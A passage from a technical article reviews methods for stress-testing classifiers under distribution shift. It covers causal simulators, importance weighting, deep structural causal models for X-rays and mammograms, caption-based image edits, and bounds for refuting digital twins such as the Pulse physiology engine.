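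The largest changes in that typical shift, on the log-odds scale, were to baldness. It became more common among older women (10.9%, up from 4.7%) and less common among young men (21.4%, down from 37.8%) and older men (45.5%, down from 62.2%). Young women also became less likely to wear lipstick (86.8%, down from 92.4%), and the other attributes changed too. A tester who altered one mechanism at a time would have missed this combination.

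A drop of four points is fairly small, but the bound of $\lambda = 2$ was also small. Spread evenly over 31 parameters, it allows each log-odds to change by only 0.36, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 59%. With $\lambda = 8$, the same probability can become 81%, and accuracy fell by 23 points on average.

| | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 6$ | $\lambda = 8$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
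| **Shift found with the approximation** | | | | |
| True accuracy | 87.4% | 73.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Estimate from the approximation | 86.3% | 71.1% | 60.1% | 46.6% |
| Estimate from importance weighting | 86.3% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| **Shift found with importance weighting** | | | | |
| True accuracy | 88.9% | 74.6% | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Estimate from importance weighting | 82.1% | 46.3% | 26.4% | 13.0% |

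The best estimates came from finding the shift with the approximation and then evaluating it with importance weighting. They were within about two points of the truth at every bound. But at the two largest bounds, searching with importance weighting found a more damaging shift, even though it badly exaggerated the damage. At $\lambda = 10$, the approximation's shift therefore did at least five points less damage than the true worst case. A tester who wants to consider large changes should probably run both searches and evaluate each resulting shift on fresh data.

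The experiment shows that the search works when the graph is right and the records include all the relevant attributes, but it can't show whether real populations change in these ways.

### Who decides what is plausible?

Thams and colleagues' own method also finds the absurd testing policy when unrestricted. In a version of the hospital example where the classifier also uses the test's result and is 75% accurate, they imagine consulting experts in three rounds. With no limits, worst-case accuracy is 16%, and doctors again test all of the healthy and none of the sick. Limiting how differently the two groups can change raises worst-case accuracy to 50%, but now nobody gets a test. The final round allows only changes that affect everyone alike and lower the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, which gives a worst-case accuracy of 69%.

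So the realism comes from the experts' restrictions, which are easier to express as testing rates than as the size of a subset. Subbaswamy and colleagues' method can also avoid the absurd policy if the user keeps a larger share of the patients. In the sepsis experiment, they used Hospital B's testing rate to choose that share.

Despite this objection, their method has the advantage of not needing a formula for the change, so it can find a harmful pattern that no expert would have written down. It also never gives a record more than $1/r$ times its original weight, so a few records can't dominate unless the subset is very small. A parametric search can find only changes that its shift function can represent. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that if these leave out an important real change, the estimated worst case will be too optimistic. They call the two methods complementary, which seems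 fair because a wide search over subsets can suggest which mechanism is fragile, and a parametric search can then examine realistic changes to it.

Data can supply some of the limits. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, fit linear structural equations separately to different parts of a dataset, such as different cities. The smallest and largest values of each coefficient become its limits, and an optimiser searches within them for the equations under which a treatment policy performs worst. They report more accurate evaluations than methods that allow every distribution within some distance of the original, especially when the mechanisms could vary widely. But limits based on past variation would probably have excluded a change like the pandemic.

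*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) fixes the loss of performance and searches for the smallest change to the data that would cause it, so no limit on the size of the change has to be chosen in advance. This resembles the breaking point from the survey experiment, except that the search also covers the direction of the change. Someone still has to judge whether a change of that kind and size could happen.

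Finding the most damaging change can affect which classifier a hospital should use. Thams and colleagues compare a classifier that predicts disease from age alone, and so is unaffected by changes in testing policy, with one that also uses test orders and results. The age-only classifier does better if testing falls drastically. But under the worst uniform change of up to 1.5 in the log-odds of ordering a test, the full classifier still does better. A hospital that chose the age-only classifier to guard against unlimited changes would give up useful information for protection it may never need.

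### When a simulator is still needed

Importance weighting needs a model only of the mechanism that changes. For the Self Help scenario, Lafrance and colleagues could have kept the held-out respondents' real answers and weighted each respondent by how much more or less likely their treatment status would become. This takes one equation, for treatment given its parents, instead of 23, so errors in the other 22 could not have affected the result. The estimate would have been noisier because the survey has few respondents, but the extra respondents a twin generates add no new information about real people.

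Recent tests of trained models use weighting in this way. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) tests models of physiological signals by changing only the association between the label and the data source, while the records stay the same. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) changes the share of a demographic group in the test data without collecting a new dataset.

Even estimating how a classifier would perform if everyone were tested, $do(O = 1)$, may not require a simulator. The tester can discard the untested patients and weight each of the others by one over their probability of being tested, provided that every kind of patient is sometimes tested. If doctors never test children, there are no tested children to weight. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department. To test a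 classifier on such cases, the tester has to collect new data or trust a simulator's equations to hold outside the data used to fit them. The same is true of very large shifts in numerical variables, for which a simulator's estimate will look more precise than it is.

Weighting also fails when the change affects how values are recorded. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, a failed database join recorded zero activity for half of them, although they were as active as before. Leest and colleagues weighted old labelled records to match the new inputs and estimated the model's F1 score. The average error was 0.01 in the first scenario, compared with 0.12 from assuming no change. In the second, it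 was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change, because the old records with zero activity belonged to people who really had lost interest.

In the second scenario, the remedy is to alter the records by setting some users' activity to zero and keeping their labels. A method that transforms the inputs in a roughly similar way had an error of 0.05, but 0.41 when users' behaviour had really changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) argues that a statistical description of a shift can leave its causal origin ambiguous. The tester therefore has to know or assume which mechanism changed before choosing how to imitate the shift.

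A full simulator is most useful when a tester wants to change mechanisms for which there are no suitable records, or to follow the same artificial patient under two policies. Weighting faces by their attributes, for instance, can't change what a face with given attributes looks like. A tester can also search a simulator for its worst case, but without the quadratic approximation this usually means trying many settings. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) runs such a search on a program that generates artificial scenes. With enough samples, the search comes arbitrarily close to the worst case, but the number needed can be arbitrarily large, and the tester can't tell whether the search has come close.

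## Does it work for images, and do simulated failures match real ones?

The mechanism behind a survey answer can fit in a small table of coefficients, but nobody can write a readable equation for the brightness of an X-ray pixel, which depends on the patient's anatomy, the scanner and the software that processed the image. Researchers building an SCM for images therefore use a neural network as the image's equation and keep ordinary variables for everything else. Hospitals often record which scanner made each image, so researchers can compare a simulated change of scanner with a real one.

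### An explicit graph with a neural network inside

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, describe SCMs whose mechanisms are neural networks. The analyst still draws the causal graph, which contains a few named attributes and the image they affect. Their graph for brain scans, for instance, has the person's age, sex, brain volume and ventricle volume (the ventricles are fluid-filled cavities in the brain). In a simple version, the image's equation is

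$$x := \mu(z; a) + s\,u.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a$ stands for the attributes that are its parents, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The noise has two parts. The *latent variables* $z$ are a list of numbers, much shorter than the image, that captures its broad structure, and $u$ is the detail left over in each pixel. The function $\mu$ is a neural network that produces an image from $z$ and $a$. A second network, the encoder, estimates $z$ from a real image.

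A counterfactual image follows Pearl's three steps. The encoder infers the noise, the tester changes an attribute, and the network redraws the image with the same noise. Since $u$ stays the same, the result is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \big[\mu(z; \tilde{a}) - \mu(z; a)\big].$$

The new image is the original plus the difference between two images that the network generates. Networks of this kind tend to generate blurry images, but the fine detail here comes from the original, so a brain scan keeps the person's pattern of folds when the simulated age changes.

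Pawlowski and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They had written the true SCM themselves, so they could compute the correct counterfactuals. Stroke thickness $t$ affects brightness $i$, and both affect the image:

$$t := 0.5 + \epsilon_T, \qquad i := 191\,\sigma(0.5\,\epsilon_I + 2t - 5) + 64.$$

With $\epsilon_I = 0$, a digit of thickness 2.5 has a brightness of about 160, and adding 2 to the thickness should raise its brightness to about 252. They fitted three models with different graphs and made this change in each.

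| Graph | What changes in the image | Fit to the data (higher is better) | Average pixel error of the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | Nothing | −5,925 | 41.6 |
| Arrows into the image only | Thickness | −5,527 | 31.8 |
| Also an arrow from thickness to brightness | Thickness and brightness | −5,693 | 17.6 |

The model with the true graph gave by far the best counterfactuals, although the second model fitted the data better. The fit figures are lower bounds on the log-likelihood, so the true ranking by fit could differ. As with the reversed hospital model, a tester who chose the simulator by overall fit could easily choose the wrong one.

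A tester can still read the graph of a deep SCM and, more or less, the mechanisms of its attributes. Even if a network computes brightness from thickness, the tester can plot one against the other and see whether the curve makes sense. The tester can also replace an attribute's mechanism with another. But the image's own mechanism has no coefficient for the effect of age on the ventricles, so the tester can't shrink one by 35%, as Lafrance and colleagues did with survey answers. The tester can change the mechanism's inputs and look at the resulting images.

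Pawlowski and colleagues warn that a network may fail to separate the roles of its inputs, and that black-box mechanisms make it harder to know whether a model has found the true counterfactuals. In the brain scans, raising the age slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, which is plausible. The same brain can't be scanned at two ages at once, but Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that a second scan some years later could serve as an approximate check. The method also assumes that the graph is right and there are no unmeasured confounders. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, likewise limit their review of such models to cases where the causal structure is known.

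### Simulated and real changes of scanner

A stress test doesn't need a perfect image of each patient. It needs classifiers to gain or lose about as much on the simulated images as on real ones. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, measured this directly with deep SCMs. (Glocker is an author of this study too, so it is not an outside test of the method.)

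The experiments used two public collections. PadChest contains more than 160,000 chest X-rays, in which the classifiers detected pneumonia. EMBED contains more than 290,000 mammograms, which the classifiers sorted into four categories of breast density. The X-ray graph has arrows to the image from the scanner and from the patient's recorded sex, while the mammogram graph has only the arrow from the scanner.

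Each X-ray classifier learned from one group of images, such as those from Philips scanners, and then faced three test sets:

1. Held-out images from the same group.
2. Counterfactual versions of such images, in which the deep SCM had changed the scanner, the sex or both.
3. Real images from the other group, for instance from scanners made by IDC.

Stammel and colleagues matched the real X-rays to the original group by age and pneumonia status, so that a difference in performance would not reflect older or sicker patients. The counterfactual and real test sets had the same number of images and the same share of each label. The researchers trained three types of network (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) with three random seeds each. For comparison, they altered the held-out images in five ordinary ways, changing gamma (the brightness of the midtones), contrast, brightness,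 sharpness or blur by a fixed amount.

For X-rays the metric was average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. For mammograms it was the ranking score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The first table compares the simulated changes in performance with the real ones across all classifiers.

| Change | Correlation, counterfactual images | Correlation, best ordinary alteration | Rank agreement, counterfactual images | Rank agreement, best ordinary alteration | Counterfactual direction correct |
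|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Patient's sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

The direction of the change in performance is informative because classifiers did worse on real Philips images than on their original test sets, but better on real IDC images. The counterfactual images reproduced both changes, but the ordinary alterations did not reproduce the improvement.

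A test's predictions can correlate strongly with real results and still have large errors. For example, a test that always predicted half of the real drop would correlate perfectly with it. Stammel and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the simulated and the real change, given here in hundredths of the metric.

| New images | Gap, counterfactual images | Gap, best ordinary alteration |
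|---|---|---|
| X-rays, men | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| X-rays, women | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| X-rays, IDC | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| X-rays, Philips | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| X-rays, Philips, men | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| X-rays, Philips, women | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| X-rays, IDC, men | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| X-rays, IDC, women | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 |

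The counterfactual images had a smaller gap than the best ordinary alteration in nine of the eleven cases. This comparison favors the ordinary alterations, because the best one varies from case to case and a tester would not know beforehand which to use. On the Lorad mammograms, however, all five ordinary alterations beat the counterfactual images. These alterations barely affected the mammogram classifiers, so they were presumably accurate on the Lorad images because the real change was small. On the Senograph 2000D, the real drop was large, and the counterfactual images underestimated it almost as badly as a gamma change did.

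### How far to trust the agreement

Pooling the results inflates the correlations. The scanner experiment has 18 classifiers, nine tested on each make of scanner. If the nine tested on Philips images all got worse and the nine tested on IDC images all got better, a test that predicted only these two directions correctly would already produce a high correlation.

The rank agreement in the table, Kendall's $\tau$, lets us check this. It takes every pair of results and subtracts the share that the test puts in the wrong order from the share that it puts in the right order. Of the 153 pairs, 81 compare a Philips result with an IDC result. Getting all of those right and ordering the other 72 at random would give

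$$\tau = \frac{81}{153} \approx 0.53,$$

which is slightly more than the 0.49 that Stammel and colleagues found. So the counterfactual images apparently showed which change of scanner was harmful, but not which classifier would cope best with a given scanner. A hospital that has already bought the scanner and is choosing between classifiers needs to know the second. The results for sex are better in this respect. For $\tau$ to reach 0.70, the test must have put at least two-thirds of the pairs within the same group in the right order.

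The 99 results are also not fully independent, as Stammel and colleagues acknowledge in declining to report p-values. All nine classifiers in a group are tested on the same images, so an unrepresentative sample would affect all of them. It is therefore safer to treat the study as eleven comparisons than as 99. Some samples contain few cases of the disease. The real test set for women on Philips scanners has 2,958 images, but only 54 show pneumonia.

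A more basic limit is that the deep SCM had to learn from images taken by the target scanners, though it didn't use the evaluation patients or any diagnoses. The method therefore can't be used for a scanner that nobody has used yet. A hospital with plenty of unlabelled images from a new scanner could use it and avoid paying radiologists to label a large test set. That can save a lot, because at the rate of pneumonia in the Philips test set, about 2%, labelling 500 images would turn up only about ten cases.

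The comparison with blur and contrast is uneven for the same reason, since those alterations use no information about the new scanner. A fairer comparison would be with an image generator that learned from the same scanners without a causal graph. It might do just as well, because the graph in this study contributes very little. Scanner and sex have no arrows between them, so changing one never changes the other. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the arrow between the two attributes made a large difference. The study is good evidence for realistic image editing, but it barely tests whether causal structure helps.

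The graph also omits the disease. About 6% of the original test images from one make of scanner showed pneumonia, compared with 2% from the other. If whatever sends sicker patients to one scanner also affects how their lungs look, the deep SCM could learn some signs of illness as part of that scanner's style. Stammel and colleagues raise a similar concern that edits to sex may include differences in anatomy or image acquisition that merely correlate with the recorded sex. They mention having radiologists evaluate the images as future work.

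### Editing pictures through their captions

Some stress tests use no causal graph. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts with a photograph and has one model caption it. A language model then changes one thing in the caption, such as the background or an adjective, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. In one example, the huskies pulling a dog sled become schnauzers, and a classifier no longer recognises the sled.

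They tried this on 15 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the accuracy of four classifiers fell by between 4 and 8 percentage points. To check that the generator wasn't causing the drop, they had it reproduce the photographs unedited, which changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Stammel and colleagues report no such control for their X-rays, although the improvement on simulated IDC images makes it unlikely that the redrawing simply degraded the images. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) includes a similar control, in which accuracy stayed the same or rose on plain synthetic images but fell on edited ones.

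Fifteen volunteers rated a sample of the LANCE images 4.2 out of 5 for realism. They also judged that the original label was no longer plausible for about 5% of the images. A classifier that labels such an image correctly is marked wrong, so wrong labels may account for a large part of the 4-to-8-point drop in accuracy.

Without a graph, nothing specifies what else should change with an edit. When Prabhu and colleagues replaced "woman" with "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. When "people" became "athletes", their apparent race changed. A drop in accuracy after such an edit could therefore have several causes. An SCM can also change several things at once, as when thicker digits become brighter, but the analyst has specified that they should change together. LANCE can produce changes that no one thought to record as an attribute. It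 is better suited to finding possible weaknesses than to predicting performance in a particular place, and Prabhu and colleagues didn't compare its results with real photographs of the same changes.

Realism to the human eye is a weak guarantee that simulated failures will match real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a classifier deliberately trained to be right on synthetic images and wrong on real ones. A test on synthetic images alone would not have revealed the problem. Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way on synthetic images, however, the error on synthetic images tended to rise and fall with the error on real ones. Synthetic tests can therefore be useful even when a computer can tell the images from real ones, but we can learn when they are useful only by checking them against real images.

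### Auditing real photographs

Auditors can also avoid unrealistic images by not generating any. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph of the factors that affect how a photograph turns out, such as lighting, exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Suppose a classifier does badly on photographs with long exposures. The long exposures may be blurring the images, or the cause may be the dim light that led photographers to use them. The graph shows that lighting affects both exposure and image quality, so to isolate the effect of exposure, the auditor should compare photographs taken in similar light.

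The goal is to estimate how much a performance metric $M$, such as accuracy, would change if every photograph had been taken with factor $V$ at one value instead of another:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = \tilde{v})] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = v)].$$

The auditor runs the classifier on the photographs and trains a second model to predict, from the recorded factors, whether the classifier will be right. Averaging this model's predictions with $V$ set first to $\tilde{v}$ and then to $v$ gives the estimate, provided that the other inputs are the right ones to adjust for, which the graph determines. Drenkow and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the equations, so the auditor doesn't have to specify how exposure affects a pixel.

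To test the audit, they drew ten random graphs, each linking the severities of five kinds of image damage, and applied the damage to ImageNet photographs. They could then intervene on each factor and measure its true effect. For three classifiers, the audit's estimates were off by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points on average, and a typical true effect was a loss of 5 points.

These experiments also show that testing one kind of damage at a time can mislead. Impulse noise (stray black and white pixels) lowered the accuracy of one network, ResNet-50, by 29 points when it was the only damage, but by 7 and 12 points in two of the simulated settings, where other damage was usually present too. The drop was presumably smaller there because the network was already less accurate on blurred and noisy images.

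Mistakes in the graph did little harm on average. Removing up to four arrows added less than half a point to the error, and adding incorrect arrows made almost no difference. But the auditor still had a record of every factor, and all the settings were artificial. Drenkow and colleagues used simulated damage because public photo collections usually lack the camera's settings. The audit also covers only conditions that occur in the photographs, much as importance weighting covers only patients who occur in the records.

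### Tables

For tabular data, the closest match between a simulated and a real shift came from a generator without a causal graph. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on American cancer records and asked how accurate the classifiers would be on British records. To simulate the British data, they sampled the features whose British distribution they knew, such as age, and used a neural network trained only on the American records to fill in the other columns.

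The resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The average error was 25.8 points with the unchanged American test set and 18.0 points when the American records were resampled to match the known British features. The generator's estimates were more accurate than the resampling estimates for six of the seven classifiers. They also ranked the classifiers in the correct order for Britain. The X-ray scanner experiment apparently failed to provide this kind of ranking.

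This success doesn't contradict the argument that a tester needs a graph. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that the remaining columns depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries, and they exclude concept drift from their study. Drawing new values for a variable and filling in the rest amounts to changing its mechanism if the variable has no causes in the table, as with age. Doing the same for test orders would simulate the reversed hospital model, in which more tests make more people sick. The study's results show that a black-box generator can handle a change in who the patients are, but not that it can handle a change in what doctors do.

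In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) did use a readable SCM. They drew a graph from the medical literature, added 13 arrows after testing it against the records of 1,737 participants in an Alzheimer's study, and fitted linear equations. Then they simulated populations with a different average age, a rarer risk gene, or a different mechanism for tau, a protein linked to the disease. Predicted risks stayed more accurate across these populations when classifiers used the causes of impairment than when they used its consequences, such as brain volumes.

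Fehr and colleagues did not check their simulated populations against real ones, and at least one looks impossible. When they lowered the average age from 74 to 35, the share of people with cognitive impairment fell only from 70% to 68%, and the share with a history of alcohol abuse rose from 1.5% to 46.5%. The study that supplied their data had recruited people between 55 and 90, many because they were already impaired, so the equations were extrapolating from an unusual group. One coefficient implied that ageing directly lowers the chance of impairment.

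Still, anyone can see that coefficient in the table of estimates and object to it, as Fehr and colleagues themselves did. If a deep SCM made a comparable mistake about how age affects a brain scan, the mistake would be buried in the network's weights, and the image might look fine. But simulators that are easy to inspect are often too simple to be realistic. Deep SCMs are a reasonable compromise for testing changes in attributes such as age. For changes in how the image itself is produced, the tester has to rely on comparisons with real images.

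### Machines with a known causal graph

Researchers can change a laboratory machine to check a simulation, which hospitals can't do with their patients. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled devices for testing algorithms on real data. One is a tunnel with fans and air-pressure sensors. The other has a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers (filters that block more or less light depending on the angle between them), light sensors and a camera. The researchers established most of the causal graph from physics and confirmed it with randomised experiments. A user can change one part of a device, collect new data, and see how a trained model actually performs on it.

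In one experiment, models predicted a light sensor's reading from other variables. The model that used only the reading's direct causes, the settings of the light source, had the most stable error when parts of the light tunnel were changed. Models with additional inputs were more accurate at first but got worse when a change affected those inputs. In the wind tunnel, changing only how a pressure sensor averages its measurements could make a neural network fail. Few people would think to include a setting like that in a causal graph of a hospital.

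In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on real data from the light tunnel and on data from a simulator given the same settings. The methods try to recover hidden causes, here the colour settings and polariser angles, from images and sensor readings. The simulated images look very similar to the real ones.

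One method scored 0.891 on the simulated data and 0.285 on the real data, where 1 means perfect recovery of the causes. The simulator left out the sensors' noise and the rapid flicker of the light source, which the method evidently couldn't handle. The other two methods did about as badly on the simulated data as on the real data. So in this experiment, failure on simulated data was a reliable sign of failure on real data, but success was not a reliable sign of success. Three methods are too few to establish a general rule.

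These methods are not classifiers, and the simulator was not an SCM twin fitted to records. A researcher could test such a twin on the same machine by fitting it to data from the tunnel's normal operation, using it to predict how much worse a classifier would become with the polarisers at a new angle, and then turning the polarisers to check the prediction. Even a perfect match would not guarantee that a twin would work in a hospital, since Gamella and colleagues had to keep the devices simple to know their causal graphs. But a clear failure in a system with a few dozen variables and well-understood physics would be a reason to distrust twins of anything more complicated.

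## Can data show that the simulator is right?

Suppose a table records two yes-or-no variables, $X$ and $Y$, for a group of people. Half of the group has $X = 1$, and $Y$ equals $X$ for 80% of the whole group. At least two models produce this table. In the direct model, $X$ causes $Y$, which equals $X$ 80% of the time. In the hidden-cause model, $X$ has no effect on $Y$. An unrecorded coin toss $U$ determines $X$, and $Y$ equals $U$ 80% of the time.

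| | Direct model | Hidden-cause model |
|---|---|---|
| $X = 1$ and $Y = 1$ | 40% | 40% |
| $X = 1$ and $Y = 0$ | 10% | 10% |
| $X = 0$ and $Y = 1$ | 10% | 10% |
| $X = 0$ and $Y = 0$ | 40% | 40% |
| $Y = 1$ under $do(X = 1)$ | 80% | 50% |

Setting $X$ from outside doesn't change $U$, so in the hidden-cause model $Y$ is still 1 for only half of the people. We could object to the reversed hospital model because a doctor's order doesn't cause a disease. But knowing which variable came first doesn't help here, because $X$ comes before $Y$ in both models.

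The survey of technology workers may well contain such a case. $X$ could be interference with work, $Y$ treatment, and $U$ whether the person has a mental-health condition, which the survey did not record. Suppose a tester wants to stress-test a classifier that predicts $Y$ from $X$ with a precision of 80%. To simulate people responding less to $X$, the tester makes $Y$ equal $X$ only 65% of the time in the direct model. The simulated precision falls to 65%. But if the hidden-cause model is true, people never responded to $X$, and the real precision stays at 80%.

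### Why a good fit is not enough

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this example is typical. It sorts questions into three layers called seeing, doing and imagining. "What does a symptom tell us about a disease?" belongs to the first, "Will aspirin cure my headache?" to the second, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" to the third. For almost every SCM, even complete information about one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. ("Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.) *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) finds no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing.

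The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* constructs a family of models in which it grows with the square of the number of variables, even with unlimited observational data. This is a worst case, and less information may be missing for a real data table.

Twins built on either of the two models above would pass the RMSEA and the other fit checks, however large the table. Despite the theorem, we can still draw a causal conclusion if we know that $X$ comes first and that there are no unmeasured confounders. Then only the direct model is left, and 80% is the right answer. That conclusion depends on whether those assumptions are true, which we cannot learn from the fit.

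### What it means for a twin to be right

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, propose a definition that applies to any simulator, whether or not it is an SCM. The simulated process starts from a state $x_0$, such as a patient's age and vital signs on arrival, and runs for $T$ steps. Somebody takes an action at each step, and $a_{1:T}$ is the whole sequence of actions. A twin is *interventionally correct* if

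$$\hat{X}_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T}) \quad\text{has the same distribution as}\quad X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \ \text{ given } X_0 = x_0$$

for practically every starting state and every sequence of actions. The hat marks the simulated course of events, and the other side is what would really happen if people took those actions. The definition doesn't require the twin to predict what happens to any particular patient. If 30% of similar patients would die under a treatment, 30% of the simulated ones should die.

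Without further assumptions, observational data can't show that a twin meets this standard, however many records there are. The proof keeps all the observations the same and changes only what would have happened to people under actions they did not receive. In the example, half of the people have $X = 0$, and the table doesn't record what their $Y$ would have been with $X = 1$. It would have been 1 for 80% of them in the direct model and for 20% in the hidden-cause model, and both figures are compatible with every row of the table.

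Certification becomes possible if there is no unmeasured confounding. In a hospital, this means that the data contain all the information clinicians use to choose a treatment (Taufiq, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). Randomised trials guarantee this condition. It also holds for deterministic processes if the records capture everything that determines the next step, which may be realistic for some simple physical systems. Cornish and colleagues think it rarely holds for typical datasets about less predictable systems.

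The example of a car shows how data can mislead us about a twin's accuracy. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. Drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads avoid braking hard. The data don't include the age of the pads. Nearly everyone in the data who braked hard had new pads, so hard braking appears to work well. A twin that ignores old pads will therefore match the data closely, while a twin that is right about the whole fleet will look inaccurate.

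### Refuting a twin

It is easier to show with data that a twin is wrong than that it is right. Cornish and colleagues look for statements that must be true if the twin is correct and use data to show that one of them is false. The statements come from bounds that the econometrician Charles Manski published in 1990.

In the two-column table, let $q$ be the unknown share of people with $X = 0$ who would have had $Y = 1$ if $X$ had been 1. Then

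$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0)\,q = 0.4 + 0.5\,q.$$

Since $q$ is a share, it lies between 0 and 1, so the answer must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. A twin that gives 0.95 is therefore wrong, whatever the unmeasured confounders are. The direct model ($q = 0.8$) and the hidden-cause model ($q = 0.2$) both give answers within these bounds. In the hospital example, the same calculation shows that if everyone got a test, between 36.6% and 86.6% of patients would be sick. The reversed model gives 73.1%, so the bounds could not have ruled it out, though common sense did.

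The width of the range equals the share of people who had the other value of $X$. Nobody can narrow it without further assumptions, because each value of $q$ describes a world that would have produced the same table. For $do(X = 0)$ the bounds are 0.1 and 0.6, so a twin that gives 0.5 for both values of $X$ is consistent with the bounds. More generally, the overall share of people with $Y = 1$ always lies within both ranges, so these bounds can never refute a twin that reproduces this share and predicts that the action has no effect.

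Testers can rule out more models if they make stronger assumptions. Suppose they assume that confounding is moderate, so that $q$ differs by at most 20 percentage points from the 80% among people who had $X = 1$. The range is then 0.7 to 0.9, which rules out the hidden-cause model. Such a sensitivity analysis can give the wrong answer if the assumed limit is wrong. Cornish and colleagues mention it as a possible extension but prefer to begin with as few assumptions as possible, which seems sensible when the twin might influence someone's treatment.

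### Tighter bounds over time

Manski's bounds become nearly useless for long sequences of actions because few patients receive any one exact sequence. Cornish and colleagues get narrower bounds by restricting the question to patients whose condition develops in a particular way.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients receive fluids in the first hour. An hour later, 200 of the 900 have low blood pressure, and doctors give fluids again to 180 of them. Only 20 of the other 700 get more fluids. We want to know what share of the 1,000 patients would recover if all of them received fluids in both hours. Only 200 did, so Manski's range for that share is 80 percentage points wide.

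Now ask only about patients who would have low blood pressure after an hour of fluids. This group includes the 200, but it might also include some of the 100 who got no fluids in the first hour, and nobody knows which ones. The solution is to apply the condition to patients only for as long as their treatment matches the sequence. All of the 100 therefore stay in the calculation, which makes 300 patients, of whom 180 received the whole sequence. If 90 of the 180 recovered, the recovery rate for the group must be between

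$$\frac{90}{300} = 30\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{90 + 120}{300} = 70\%.$$

The range has shrunk from 80 points to 40, but it now applies to a narrower question. In general, the range's width, as a share of the widest possible range, is one minus the proportion of the remaining patients who completed the sequence. The method therefore works best for treatments that doctors nearly always give to patients in a certain condition. If the measurement is continuous, the condition must cover a range of values, such as "below 90", because Cornish and colleagues prove that no useful bound exists for exact values in general.

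### A simulator of human physiology

They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. The real data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and covered the first four hours of care for 11,677 patients with sepsis. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each had five dose levels, so doctors had 25 possible actions every hour.

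The researchers used data from 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses and kept the rest for testing them. Each hypothesis concerns one physiological quantity in one group of patients after a particular sequence of treatments. The hypothesis is either that Pulse's average is at least the lower bound or that it is at most the upper bound. The researchers ran Pulse 26,115 times and adjusted for the number of tests, so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

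| Quantity | Rejections, new bounds | Rejections, Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
| Heart rate | 0 of 162 | 0 of 46 |
| Respiration rate | 0 of 172 | 0 of 46 |

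Cornish and colleagues report rejections for 10 quantities, although their tables list only nine, with 85 rejections in all. The new bounds led to more rejections overall than Manski's, both in number and as a share of the hypotheses, but Manski's led to a larger share for skin temperature. Pulse's figures were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer could use these results to decide what to fix first.

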